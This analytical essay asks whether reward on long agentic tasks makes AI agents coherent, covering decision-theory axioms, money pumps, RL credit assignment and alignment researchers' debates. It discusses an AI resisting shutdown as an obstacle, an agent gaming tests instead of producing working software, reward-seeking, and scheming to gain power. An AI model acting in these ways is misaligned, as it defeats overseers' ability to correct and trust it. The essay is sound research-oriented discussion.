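# Which kinds of coherence long-horizon task reward selects for

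## What "coherence" means and how agents are rewarded for long tasks

An AI agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act. It runs commands, edits files or searches the web, reads the results, and chooses its next step. Developers increasingly train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of these tasks would take a skilled person hours or days, and an agent cannot finish them if it loses track of the goal or keeps undoing its own work. So reward for long tasks presumably selects for some kind of coherence, but researchers disagree about which kind. The answer matters because an agent that sticks to each job until it is done is very different from an agent that pursues one settled ranking of outcomes through every job.

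The word "coherence" covers both. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, use it in the engineer's sense: the agent's actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan, without drift or self-contradiction. Decision theorists mean something else, a fit among preferences, and by their standard a person who never loses the thread of anything can still be incoherent. (Error incoherence, a statistical measure of how much a model's mistakes vary between attempts, comes up later with the view that more capable systems become less coherent.)

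### Four properties under one word

It helps to separate four things.

- Plan persistence is continuing towards a task's goal through obstacles, distractions and delays until the agent reaches it or drops it for good reason.
- Within-task consistency means that choices inside one task do not undo one another, and trade off the same goods at the same rate.
- Cross-task preference coherence means that preferences among outcomes stay the same, and form no cycles, whichever task or context the agent is in.
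- Expected-utility structure means that a single utility function, a number for each outcome, can represent the agent's preferences, including those over gambles: the agent always ranks highest the option with the highest average utility.

Full coherence, in what follows, is expected-utility structure over all of an agent's choices, across tasks and over time.

A hypothetical coding assistant works for one company. It finishes every job, finds out why tests fail, and does not tidy unrelated files. Its trade-offs also stay the same throughout each job. It will spend up to $5 on computing for each minute saved when preparing a sales demonstration, and up to 10 cents per minute saved when cleaning up the accounting software.

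Neither job contains a mistake on its own, but the same company pays for both. The assistant spends $4 to save a minute in the demonstration job and accepts a minute's delay to save 50 cents in the accounting job. Together, these choices cost the company a net $3.50 and save no time.

The assistant's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose it sometimes has to choose among three set-ups for hosting a program, called Express, Budget and Secure. In the demonstration job, where speed stands out, it picks Express over Budget. In the accounting job it picks Budget over Secure because Budget is cheaper. While patching a security hole it picks Secure over Express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the same pattern in a buyer who compares cars by speed, then by safety, then by beauty. So the assistant has plan persistence and within-task consistency but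 lacks cross-task preference coherence and expected-utility structure.

Whether this is incoherent depends on what counts as the same outcome. Perhaps a minute saved before a demonstration is worth more than a minute saved on bookkeeping, in which case the assistant may have one sensible ranking of more finely described outcomes. The philosopher John Broome argues roughly this about the cars. He says the description of an option should include any change the context makes to it, and if the context makes none, the ranking should stay the same. But if outcomes can be described as finely as we like, no behaviour counts as incoherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) repeats the AI researcher Rohin Shah's point that any history of behaviour maximizes some utility function, namely one that rates that history highest. In *Money-Pump Arguments*,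 Gustafsson (2022) proposes treating two outcomes as different only where it is rational to care about the difference.

In the invented assistant's case, we can stipulate that the company values minutes, dollars and hosting the same way in all three jobs, so the assistant's preferences really are circular. We can't stipulate this for an actual model, so any experiment on cross-task preferences depends on a judgement about whether the things being traded off have the same value in each task.

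### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Expected-utility structure has an exact characterization, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. In words, the four axioms are:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent likes at least one as much as the other.
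- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, there is some lottery between A and C that the agent likes exactly as much as B.
- Independence: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, this stays true after mixing each of them with the same chance of some third outcome.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks every lottery by its expected utility under some utility function *u*. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ.

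Suppose an agent prefers a polished program to a working one and a working one to a rough prototype. We can assign the prototype utility 0 and the polished program utility 1. If the agent is indifferent between a working program for sure and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the polished program and a 1/4 chance of the prototype, the working program has utility 3/4. The agent will then take the gamble if the chance of the polished program rises to 80%. Expected-utility structure is a strong property to attribute to anything because a few choices determine the utilities, which then determine all the other choices.

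Two of the axioms are easier to break than they look. One is completeness, which an agent can violate even though it always has to pick something. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) distinguishes two ways of lacking a preference. If an agent is indifferent between a fast program and a readable one, even the smallest improvement to either should make the agent prefer that one. If the agent still has no preference after a small improvement, it has a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

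Many people violate independence in an example due to the economist Maurice Allais. Someone will draw one of 100 tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 whatever the ticket, and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the sure $2,400. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets pay nothing in either option, which leaves $2,400 on 34 tickets against $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500. No utility function fits both answers, because once the 66 shared tickets cancel out, the first answer requires 0.34*u*($2,400) to exceed 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0), and the second requires the reverse. An agent could give this pair of answers in every task, with a stable and acyclic ranking throughout, and so have cross-task preference coherence without expected-utility structure.

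### A money pump

The usual argument that an agent's preferences should satisfy the axioms is that violating them can leave the agent worse off. The standard illustration is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with.

The assistant prefers Express to Budget, Budget to Secure, and Secure to Express. Say each preference is strong enough to be worth a $20 fee, and that the assistant now carries all three into every context. The program runs on Express. A hosting firm offers a switch to Secure for $20, and the assistant accepts. The firm then offers Budget in place of Secure for another $20, and the assistant accepts again. Finally it pays $20 to go from Budget to Express. The program is back where it began, the company is $60 poorer, and the firm can start another lap. (Gustafsson's version has a dean selling a new professor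 three job contracts in rotation, at $20 a time.)

An agent that knows all the offers in advance can escape this version. It foresees that accepting Budget would lead to paying for Express, so it takes Secure and stops. Gustafsson responds by changing the order of the offers. The firm first asks for $20 to leave the program on Express permanently. If the assistant refuses, the firm will offer a free switch to Budget, and if it refuses that too, a free switch to Secure. Reasoning backwards, the assistant would take Secure at the last offer, since it prefers Secure to Express. The middle offer is therefore in effect a choice between Budget and Secure, and it would take Budget. That makes the opening offer in effect a choice between paying $20 for Express and getting Budget, so the assistant pays, even though it could have kept Express for free by refusing all three offers.

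Money-pump arguments are separate from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, though people often conflate the two. As Thornley stresses, the theorem contains nothing about exploitation. Money-pump arguments link violations of the axioms to losses, and they need assumptions of their own. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, and for continuity he finds only something close to a money pump.

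Being vulnerable to losses does not by itself change an agent. AI Impacts lists other necessary conditions: the agent can detect the flaw, losses are likely enough to matter, the prospect of loss motivates it to reform, and it can alter its own preferences. Similar conditions may apply to an outside party with power over the agent, such as its developers. When a language model is being trained, the outside party makes most of the changes, and it can detect only what the reward measures.

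### How training on long tasks works

An episode is one complete attempt at a task. When developers train a chatbot on human preferences, an episode has a single step: the model reads a prompt, writes one reply, and receives a score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with agent training, where each action changes the environment, the model sees only part of the result, and an episode lasts many steps. Training aims to maximize the expected total reward over the steps of one episode.

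One example is the terminal agent in *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Each task gives the model an instruction and a real command line inside an isolated container. For example, the model may have to search hundreds of past versions of a program for the one that introduced a defect, fix the defect, and prove that the fix works. It may take more than 300 turns. When it finishes or hits its limits, a hidden test program checks the result.

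That final check supplies an outcome reward, which scores the result of the episode rather than each step. Its simplest form is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Yang and colleagues started with this form, but their first run with it never beat the model they had started from. They then switched to counting how many individual checks passed. They call this a "dense process reward", though it still scores the finished work and is given at the end of the episode.

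Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train a model from scores. The model makes several attempts at the same task from the same starting point. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make every action in the successful attempts more likely and every action in the failures less likely. T1 instead makes one attempt per task and compares its score with the prediction of a second network, called a critic.

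After an episode ends, the next one starts in a fresh container with a new instruction, and only the model's weights carry over. For the coding assistant, training would therefore compare attempts at the demonstration job only with each other, not with attempts at the accounting job.

### Why credit gets harder to assign

An outcome reward does not show which of the agent's actions earned it. This is the credit assignment problem, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) gives typical sizes for it. A token is a word or part of a word.

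| Kind of task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |
| Operating a desktop computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

If an agent makes one wrong call at turn 3 and dozens of correct ones afterwards, and the attempt fails, GRPO pushes all of them down equally. The reverse happens as well. Suppose each later step goes right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any slip ruins the attempt. A correct action with 10 steps to go ends in success about 90% of the time, and the same action with 300 to go about 5% of the time. Most of what the algorithm "hears" about that action is noise from later steps. (Independent errors are a simplification; Chen and colleagues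 find that real agents tend either to do fine or to derail badly.)

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *From Outcomes to Actions* that the group average estimates the chance of success at the start of the task. That chance rises sharply after a search finds the right document and falls sharply after a search fails, but GRPO compares actions in both situations with the same average. This adds noise that grows with the square of the gap between the average and the current chance of success. In their experiment with a search agent, allowing more turns widened the gap. When the gap is extreme, using the average can be worse than using none.

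Jiang and colleagues add that the noise can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Zhang more carefully argues that the variance depends on the baseline and on how the attempts are distributed, and that no rule based on length alone holds everywhere. That seems right, but it doesn't solve the practical problem.

Developers can instead score individual steps. This works reasonably well in mathematics, where a person or program can check each line of algebra, but it is expensive. Chen and colleagues cite one project that needed 800,000 human labels. An agent's steps often can't be checked when they are taken, since whether a search query was good depends on what the search returns. Zhang shows that when the record of an attempt omits some hidden state of the environment, it can be equally consistent with an action having helped or hurt. An outcome reward should therefore strongly reinforce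 behaviour that usually decides success, but only weakly reinforce habits that rarely change the result.

### Three meanings of a task's length

"A six-hour task" can refer to the time a skilled person would need, the time the agent runs, or the length of the training episode, which is best counted in turns or tokens. These measures can easily differ. The agent might finish a programmer's six-hour job in 25 minutes and 90 turns, or spend six hours on three commands while it waits for a large program to compile.

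Published "time horizons" measure tasks by how long people take to complete them. The research organization METR gives a model tasks that people have also done, then fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human completion time (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The human times are estimates. According to METR (2026), its researchers leave out people's failed attempts and take the geometric mean of the successful times. The ordinary mean would give averages about 25% higher.

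METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws its tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do whatever a person does in two hours. It also does not justify handing over every shorter task, since some are worth automating only at 98% reliability or better. The newest measurements, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), belong with the evidence on how steadily agents hold to a goal.

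Episode length matters most directly for the effects of training, because the noise in credit assignment depends on how many actions share one score, not on how long the work would take a person. A model's time horizon is a test result measured in human hours, so it doesn't indicate how long the model's training episodes were.

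## The view that success at long tasks brings general coherence

According to the broadest of the three views, training agents to finish long tasks will make them generally coherent, whether or not developers want this. On this view, an agent that can finish a long, hard task will tend to pursue stable goals in everything it does, roughly as a utility maximizer would. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, have made the best-known arguments for this view. Katja Grace of AI Impacts defends a weaker claim.

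### Soares on long tasks and "wanting"

Soares wrote *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023) as a reply to people who thought language models had made predictions of goal-directed AI look wrong. The models of the time didn't seem to want anything, and they were bad at long tasks, such as novel engineering projects or writing a book series with a lot of foreshadowing. Soares claims that these are more or less the same fact, so anyone who expects models to get good at long tasks should expect them to start wanting things too.

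He says an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviorist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. This implies nothing about feelings or inner workings. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. Wanting in this sense comes in degrees, and a chess program that checkmates its opponent whatever the opponent plays has some of it.

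His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To finish a long task, an agent has to get the world into some particular state that is hard to reach.
2. The world is large, partly hidden and full of surprises, so something will get in the way of almost any plan.
3. The agent therefore has to notice each obstacle, understand it and find a way past it.
4. After each detour it has to head for the same target again. If every obstacle sent it off towards a new target, it would rarely reach the one it started with.
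5. Returning to a target despite obstacles is wanting in the behaviorist sense, so agents that succeed at long tasks will want things.

Soares says the point seems almost tautological, and the last two steps nearly are, since they describe plan persistence in other words. The second step is more empirical. Some long tasks hold few surprises; for example, an agent could convert 300 files to a new format by working down a checklist. For tasks that keep going wrong, the argument looks sound. Soares also points to people, who still find ways to eat well after hunting their favourite prey to extinction.

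Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the target need not be the one the AI was trained on. Humans want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them, and our use of birth control shows that we aren't simply trying to pass on our genes. But among our ancestors these wants did lead to passing on genes, so aliens watching early hominids might have concluded that this was their goal. In the same way, Soares expects an AI to end up with "a tangled web of correlates" of what its programmers intended. If the coding assistant from the previous section learned to pursue passing tests instead of working software, its developers might see no difference during training.

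Together the two claims lead him to warn that people will eventually give the AI bigger problems than it met in training, discover that it is pursuing neither what they trained it for nor what they asked for, and try to shut it down. By then it would be very good at getting past obstacles, and it would treat the shutdown attempt as another obstacle.

A reviewer of the post thought it left out the main reasons for hope. One is that an AI can want both to finish a job and to act with integrity, and can choose integrity when the two conflict, as people can. The five steps allow for this, because they require an agent to keep returning to its target but not to put that target above everything else.

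### Yudkowsky on trades that add up

Yudkowsky's argument comes from *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, a transcript of his online conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in September 2021. He asks readers not to report anything he says there as his main argument. He says that an agent trained on difficult enough things has to stop working against itself, and that its thoughts have to work well together. Ngo asks what that means.

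Yudkowsky answers with an example of a trading loop. On Monday an agent trades five apples for an item. On Tuesday it trades the item for two oranges, and then the oranges for four apples. It has lost an apple, though none of the three trades looks foolish on its own.

Suppose an apple has a fixed value *a*, an orange *o* and the thing *t*, and the agent accepts a trade only if what it gets is worth at least what it gives up. Then Monday's purchase requires *t* ≥ 5*a*, Tuesday's sale requires 2*o* ≥ *t*, and the last trade requires 4*a* ≥ 2*o*. Together these give 4*a* ≥ 5*a*, which is impossible if apples are worth anything. Training that penalizes the loss has to change at least one of the trades. If the agent learns to give only four apples on Monday, all three trades fit values of 1 for an apple, 2 for an orange and 4 for the thing, even if the agent doesn't store these values anywhere.

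Yudkowsky thinks training makes each small piece of an agent consistent with its neighbours, and that the whole becomes what he calls an "imperfect bounded shadow" of utility maximization. He compares this to arithmetic, where a long chain of valid steps ends in a true statement about numbers even though no one can check the reasoning against every number. His other example is a cat. Each time the cat misses a mouse, the experience adjusts pieces all over its brain. Those pieces later all push towards catching mice, even if none of them is searching for a way to do it.

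In the simplest case the mathematics supports him. One apple buys a fifth of the thing, the whole thing buys two oranges, and each orange buys two apples, so trading one apple around the loop returns 1/5 × 2 × 2 = 0.8 apples. If an agent trades a finite number of goods at fixed rates, and accepts no loop of trades whose rates multiply to less than 1, then there is a single list of prices at which none of its trades loses value. Economists use the same result for currencies: if no one can make a free profit by trading around a loop, exchange rates are consistent. So a process that only removes losing loops can make all of an agent's trades consistent without a central mechanism to enforce it.

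But it has to remove every loop, including those that never came up in training. The result also covers only trades between guaranteed outcomes, so it doesn't establish expected-utility structure, which applies to gambles too. For that, Yudkowsky relies on the wider family of coherence theorems, which he describes as a dozen spotlights all pointing at utility. As the previous section explained, these arguments need assumptions of their own, such as completeness.

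He doesn't predict perfect maximizers. He says that humans contain only fragments of the structure, and that their actions succeed to the extent that those fragments resemble it.

### Whether utility maximization rules anything out

Rohin Shah points out that any history of behaviour maximizes some utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates this with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. If its utility is 1 when it makes the twitch it in fact makes, given the entire history of the world so far, and 0 when it does anything else, then it perfectly maximizes expected utility. Likewise, the fruit trader may have wanted exactly that sequence of trades, just as people who pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home have not been money-pumped. If every possible behaviour counts as utility maximization, then predicting that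 advanced agents will maximize utility does not rule out any behaviour.

In a comment on Grace's essay, Shah says he is attacking the argument that a superintelligent AI will follow principles of rationality and so satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that we can therefore model it as a utility maximizer, and that it will therefore pursue the subgoals that serve almost any goal and kill us all. Shah objects that nothing in this argument shows that the AI cares about anything. He thinks the argument works if you assume from the start that the AI cares about fairly simple things.

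This objection barely affects Soares's argument, which derives "wanting" from what long tasks require and never uses the axioms. His definition also isn't trivial, since it excludes the twitching creature, which doesn't bring about the same outcome from different starting points. Yudkowsky's argument is more vulnerable, because the loop is a mistake only if the agent, or whoever trains it, cares about fruit and not about the order of the trades. In training, though, the reward determines what counts as a loss. If the score depends on how many apples are left at the end, the loop lowers the score whatever the agent "really" wanted.

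Grace gives two replies. The first is that Shah's objection is about logical possibility, but what matters is probability. Coherence can make some kinds of behaviour much more likely without ruling any out.

Grace's other reply is that agents that look the same from outside can differ inside. In one of her examples, two parked cars each hold a couple. One couple is happy to sit and chat, while the other is stuck because one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we expect only the second couple to resolve their disagreement and drive off. Grace also describes an assistant that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for evening access, though the $5 membership had no such limit. Someone could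 defend these choices as a preference for gym fees with a larger sum of prime factors. But if the assistant is actually driven by liking gym access and liking money, and weighs them differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

### Grace's force towards coherence

Grace concludes from this only that there is a force towards coherence. She lists three ways it could act: an agent may reform itself, the process that creates it may make it more coherent, or coherent agents may beat incoherent ones in competition. She works through self-reform and expects the other two to be similar, though she says she hasn't thought them through. This makes her argument less useful here, because reward training belongs to the second.

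She guesses that an agent under this force becomes a less conflicted version of itself. If it is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated passion. It should also become more effective. Two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns driving will not get as far in either direction as one of them would alone.

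Grace doesn't say how far the force pushes agents toward coherence. Humans still violate independence in Allais's example, so the force has evidently not made them coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. She calls this evidence tricky, because computers have quickly done things that took evolution that long. According to AI Impacts, the force may be so weak that it is often irrelevant.

In the comments, Grace and Shah end up largely agreeing. An agent "weakly has goals" if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes, and "strongly has goals" if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. They agree that coherence arguments describe a push from weak to strong, and that nobody knows where along that range the push becomes substantial. Shah thinks the earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly, is less well supported.

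Another commenter, romeostevensit, raises a problem that seems especially relevant to training. Becoming coherent is presumably hard, so an agent that keeps falling into one kind of money pump might learn a simple trick for avoiding that kind, and would then be under less pressure to become coherent. The coding assistant, for example, paid to switch between hosting set-ups until it was back where it had started. If paying for repeated switches lowered its score, it could learn never to change hosts twice in one job, which would stop the losses but leave its circular preferences in place.

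### Ngo's demand for a definition

Ngo has a more basic objection. Grace's argument needs preferences that exist inside the agent, separately from its behaviour. But she suggests that a preference is something like a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This again describes behaviour, so Shah's objection still applies. Ngo questions the meaning of the claim that anything with weak goals has a reason to become a utility maximizer, rather than its truth. He says he doesn't know what it means for a real agent, and he doubts that anyone else does.

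Ngo compares utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies when its points reach zero. He says we could probably prove theorems about health points in some class of games, for instance that more are always better. Real people also die if they take too much damage, but in his view it doesn't follow that they have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replies that it would be a great advance to prove that the best way to triage patients involves health points. Ngo accepts that such a number might help doctors set priorities, but he wouldn't want anyone to design an artificial liver by maximizing it, because it doesn't describe cells, tissues or metabolic pathways.

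Ngo seems right about what goes on inside agents. Nobody has shown that a trained model contains anything that works as a utility function, and the argument from trading loops doesn't show it either. His demand is easier to meet for behaviour. In the same exchange, Adam Shimi proposes restricting which utility functions count. A researcher can do this by fixing a short list of outcomes in advance, such as minutes and dollars, and checking whether an agent trades them off at the same rate in different situations. Because an agent can fail this test, passing it is informative, though it falls far short of showing that the agent is an expected-utility maximizer.

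### The step from one task to all tasks

All five of Soares's steps could be true of an agent that wants something different in every job. They require a stable target for as long as a task lasts. The move to all tasks comes afterwards, when Soares describes the successful agent as a "robust generalist wrench-remover" and imagines it pursuing targets of its own once training is over. Skill at removing obstacles may well be general, but it takes a further argument to show that the target is. (Paul Christiano and Alex Turner, two other alignment researchers, pressed Soares on this gap, and the next section takes up their answers.)

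Yudkowsky argues that learning to solve hard problems tends to produce general abilities. Hard problems break down into many subproblems, and he thinks an easy way to solve them all is with patterns of thought that overlap and fit together. A search for something that works will usually find such patterns before it finds a separate solution for each subproblem. He compares this to a system trained to drive red cars, which will also be able to drive blue ones. Evolution likewise rewarded our ancestors for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the same genes later enabled people to build nuclear power plants. He says this generality arises by default but not necessarily, and that it depends on how hard the training process optimizes. In 2021 he doubted that larger versions of GPT-3, a language model trained to predict text, would develop this kind of generality. Agents trained by reinforcement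 on long tasks are presumably closer to what he had in mind.

One participant in a later discussion of his argument recast it as a claim about skill. Making plans whose parts work together is something an agent can get good at in general, because the instances have a lot in common. Reward should strongly favour this skill, provided credit goes to the right actions. That is harder to ensure when a single score covers hundreds of turns, but a habit that helps in almost every task should eventually be reinforced despite the noise.

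Ngo doubted that even persistence would carry over so easily. He suggested that an agent trained to run scientific experiments lasting hours or days might forget what it was doing if left running for a week or a month, because training had never given it the specific skill of long-term memory. Yudkowsky replied that, as he recalled, the 2019 language model Transformer-XL was trained on sequences of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase. He said a hundredfold increase would surprise him a little, though it would not surprise Yudkowsky at all.

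The claim about skill is plausible, but it doesn't establish that preferences would be coherent across tasks. If the coding assistant became better at making plans fit together, it would waste less in both the demonstration job and the accounting job, but it could still spend far more to save a minute in one than in the other.

The price-list result implies that if training removes every losing loop within the demonstration job, a single list of prices fits that job, and likewise for the accounting job. Only removing the losing loops that run through both jobs would force the two lists to agree. Whether training penalizes those loops depends on where one episode ends and the next begins.

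Grace discusses a very similar case, in which a creature values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and at ten on every other day. She concedes that the creature faces no obvious internal pressure to change, because it isn't incoherent and simply cares about Tuesdays. Any pressure would have to come from someone else. For example, if you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have done better, so you have a reason to change the AI.

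## The view that task reward teaches only pursuit of the assigned goal

The second view accepts that an agent needs plan persistence to finish a long task, but denies that it needs a goal of its own, because the instructions supply one. On this view, training makes an agent better at pursuing whatever target it is given, and it applies the same skill when the target changes. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Turner argued for versions of this in the comments on Soares's essay. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument.

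The way developers train agents gives the view some support. An agent may practise on thousands of jobs, each with its own instruction and its own test. If the first hundred jobs reward it for making programs faster, and it then tries to do that in every job, it will score lower wherever the job calls for something else. So reward should favour the habit of finding out what each job calls for and then doing it. A fixed target could survive training only if pursuing it rarely lowered the score.

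### Christiano's change-of-goal test

To tell the two possibilities apart, Christiano suggests asking a system that is good at finding the action that would produce the most X to find the one that would produce the most Y. If its goal is X, it should keep steering towards X. If it just has good procedures for working out what leads to what, it will use them to get Y.

Suppose the coding assistant was trained only to make programs faster, and a user now asks for a program that is as easy to read as possible, however slowly it runs. If the assistant returns a fast, unreadable program, that is some evidence that it has speed as a goal. If it puts all the skill it used for speed into writing a very readable program, it probably doesn't.

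The closest experiment so far is in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026). Language models managed a simulated stock portfolio in which they could maximize profit or minimize emissions, but not both. Each model first traded for 15 steps with instructions to maximize profit. The researchers then edited the original instructions to call for minimizing emissions, without announcing the change, and had the same model continue for 10 more steps. Messages in the simulation pushed against whichever goal was current.

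The models almost always followed one goal completely. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit, but the version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually switched.

This is weaker evidence about wanting than it might seem, because both goals came from the instructions. The experiment tests whether an old instruction still affects the model, not whether training gave it a goal. The models that failed may not have noticed the edit, since the rest of their context was a record of trading for profit. Reasoning largely fixed the problem in Claude, which also makes a lasting desire for profit less likely. A real version of Christiano's test would train a model on X over many episodes and only then ask for Y.

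In a variant, the instructions told models from the start to minimize emissions until they passed a threshold and then switch to pursuing profit. Most of the newer models recognized when to switch. But when they took over from an older model that had failed to switch after a long first phase, many of them put new money into profitable stocks but kept the green stocks they already held. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift. Neglecting to undo earlier decisions would explain this more simply than a leftover preference for low emissions, though the two look alike from the outside.

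Passing the test doesn't show that an agent has no goal of its own, either. Christiano himself thinks that if a system scores well in many different settings, there is a good chance that it wants reward, or something that consistently goes along with reward. He expects this tendency to grow as models become more competent, but he doesn't think it has much to do with long tasks in particular. An agent that wanted reward would switch from X to Y as soon as Y was what scored well, so during training it would look just like an agent that does as it is told. (Reward-seeking comes up again with the question of whether coherence carries over to new settings.)

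### Being able to pursue a goal and having one

Christiano's test relies on a distinction between being able to pursue a goal and having one. A crime novelist can plan a convincing burglary without wanting to rob anyone. Similarly, one participant in the discussion of Soares's essay said he could come up with plans for destroying the world without wanting to carry them out. Another replied that this missed Soares's claim, which is that an agent has to want something to be good at getting X, but not necessarily X itself. They added that people who answer hard questions usually do so because the answer serves some other goal they have. The reply seems a fair reading of Soares, but what the agent wants could be as modest as finishing the current job.

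There is also a gap between being able to pursue a goal and actually trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as follows:

goal-directedness = (actual score − score from random actions) / (score if the model used its full ability − score from random actions)

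A model's goal-directedness is 0 if it acts at random and 1 if it makes full use of its ability, even if that ability is poor. In one task, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two blocks, with only imprecise measurements of each block's height. The researchers separately test how well the model estimates heights and use the result to calculate how tall its towers should be. Suppose towers of two randomly chosen blocks would average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill should raise the average to 17 cm, and its towers actually average 16.5 cm. The model has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm gain, so its goal-directedness is 0.75.

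Most of the eight models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements. Prompts encouraging them to try harder helped only somewhat. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. Each model's goal-directedness was relatively consistent across tasks, which may be a more lasting result, though the tasks were all closely related block puzzles. This consistency fits the second view fairly well, since a general tendency to try hard doesn't require a general target.

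Daniel Kokotajlo, who defended Soares in the comments, objected that the distinction is irrelevant. He thought that the language models of 2023 already wanted things to some degree when prompted well and run in a loop. He agreed that an AI that wants whatever its prompt tells it to want would be "super safe", but said it would still want things. In his view, the first step is to establish that success at long tasks goes with wanting, and whether people can see and control what the AI wants is a separate question.

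Christiano replied that if a new prompt changes what an AI wants, people can control what it wants, but the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people lacking that control. He thinks it is a "sleight of hand" to say that a system by definition wants to finish its task, and then conclude that it will undermine safety measures because it wants something.

Kokotajlo is right that Soares's definition covers wants that come from a prompt. But a want that lasts only until the next prompt amounts to plan persistence. The broader view depends on the agent's preferences in one job agreeing with its preferences in another, and plan persistence gives no reason to expect that.

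### The model and the system around it

The software that turns a language model into an agent is often called a scaffold. It might prompt the model for a plan and then a critique of that plan, carry out a step, add the result to the model's input, and repeat. If such a system pursues a goal for days, its persistence may come from this loop rather than from the model.

Soares argued that a hard task needs a reasoner that keeps running, because no one can fully plan the task in advance, just as no one can list all the moves of a chess game before it starts. A plan for a series of biology experiments would have to cover every possible result, and sometimes the right response to a surprising result is to rethink the whole problem.

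Greenblatt replied that a scaffold could instead ask the model at each point what a good next action would be. The model might then aim only to give a good answer. Suppose developers want an AI to accomplish something over six months, and a reviewer scores each hour of its work by how promising the actions look for that objective. The AI might learn to pursue the reviewer's approval for that hour rather than the six-month result. Greenblatt compared this to an employee who thinks only about the work at hand, under a manager who cares about longer-term outcomes. The system as a whole reaches a distant goal that the component doing the work doesn't have. He admitted that the hourly scores could differ a lot from what would work best.

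Another commenter tried to explain Soares's side. You may find nothing that looks like a worrying goal in the model alone, but the model and scaffold together may form a system that removes whatever gets in its way. As tasks get harder, people have reasons to give the whole system more freedom to act, so it could become dangerous even if nobody ever trains a neural network with goals about the outside world.

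This is a good reason to study whole systems when the worry is harm, but it shows less about what reward teaches the model. The target in a simple scaffold is text that a person can replace, so the combined system should pass Christiano's test almost by design.

Greenblatt said his argument would fail if developers did a lot of reinforcement learning and most of an agent's power came from that, rather than from imitating people or from human engineering. Developers have since moved a long way in this direction, as the training methods described earlier show, and persistence that used to come from the loop can now come from the model's weights. His argument is therefore weaker for today's agents than for those of 2023. But the weights still need not contain a target, because each training task states its own goal and the model may learn only how to pursue whatever goal it is given.

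### Long-horizon tasks without long-term goals

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs will fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Carlsmith (2023) questions whether long tasks imply long-term goals. In his example, someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year asks an AI for a plan, and then for further steps as circumstances change. The AI is clever enough to find a plan that would succeed, but it cares only about the reward it gets for each suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward.

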